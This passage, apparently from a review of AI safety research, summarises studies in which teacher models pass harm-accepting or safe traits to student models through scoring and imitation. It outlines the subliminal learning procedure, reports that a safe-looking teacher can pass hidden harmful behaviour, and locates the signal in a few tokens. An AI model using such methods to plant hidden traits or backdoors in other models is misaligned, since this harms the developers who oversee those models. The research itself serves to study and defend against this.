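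The effect can cross model families, though it was weaker in the one comparison available. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained some versions of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in workplace dilemmas and others to avoid it. These versions then served as teachers, scoring other models' answers to ordinary knowledge questions. The table shows how often the students later avoided the harmful option in new dilemmas.

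| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The two modified teachers' students differed by 7 to 9 points. Students that imitated the teachers' written answers differed by 23 to 28 points, but they trained on a different set of questions. In those imitation tests, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students complied with openly harmful requests. This is unsurprising because the modified teachers did not differ significantly from the original on that measure either. These tests show changes in students' answers and choices, but they do not establish that a student has acquired harmful aims.

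Safe behaviour can pass to students in the same way. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student trained on its own responses resisted attacks better than one trained on responses from the same safe teacher. But Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* that a teacher that looks safe could pass hidden harmful behaviour to a clean student.

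### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass from teacher to student without any score. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher to love owls, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers.
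2. Remove any output that refers to owls.
3. Train a student from the same starting model to imitate the remaining sequences.

The student may then name owls as its favourite animal, although it has seen only numbers. The student never searches for responses that score well, so this is not reward hacking. It learns a real property of the teacher, which developers could in principle find by testing the teacher directly. By contrast, a student's loops or excessive refusals may not appear in the teacher's own output.

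A teacher can nevertheless pass on the same traits through scoring as through imitation. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teachers passed on animal preferences by scoring text that the students wrote. After about 5,000 scored samples, every student gave its target animal a higher probability than a matched control did. Teacher and student again shared a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently under this condition.

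The signal may lie in a small number of tokens. In their imitation tests, Tang and Yen found that the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions. Many of the tokens at these positions were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of training narrowed the gap between the two teachers' students by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. Some of the gap remained, so the other tokens also carried some of the signal.

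Not every trait transfers when the teacher scores text the student wrote. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a teacher instructed to write only in Spanish. Students picked up the habit under most training methods, but not when they wrote the responses themselves and trained with reverse KL, the usual on-policy objective. A student that almost never starts a sentence in Spanish gives the teacher almost no Spanish to reward. Harmful advice uses wording that the student already produces, so this limit does not apply to it.

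These findings may also depend on the training technique. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts small add-on modules instead of the whole network. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training, so their students might have picked up less of the teachers' harmful behaviour if training had adjusted the whole network.
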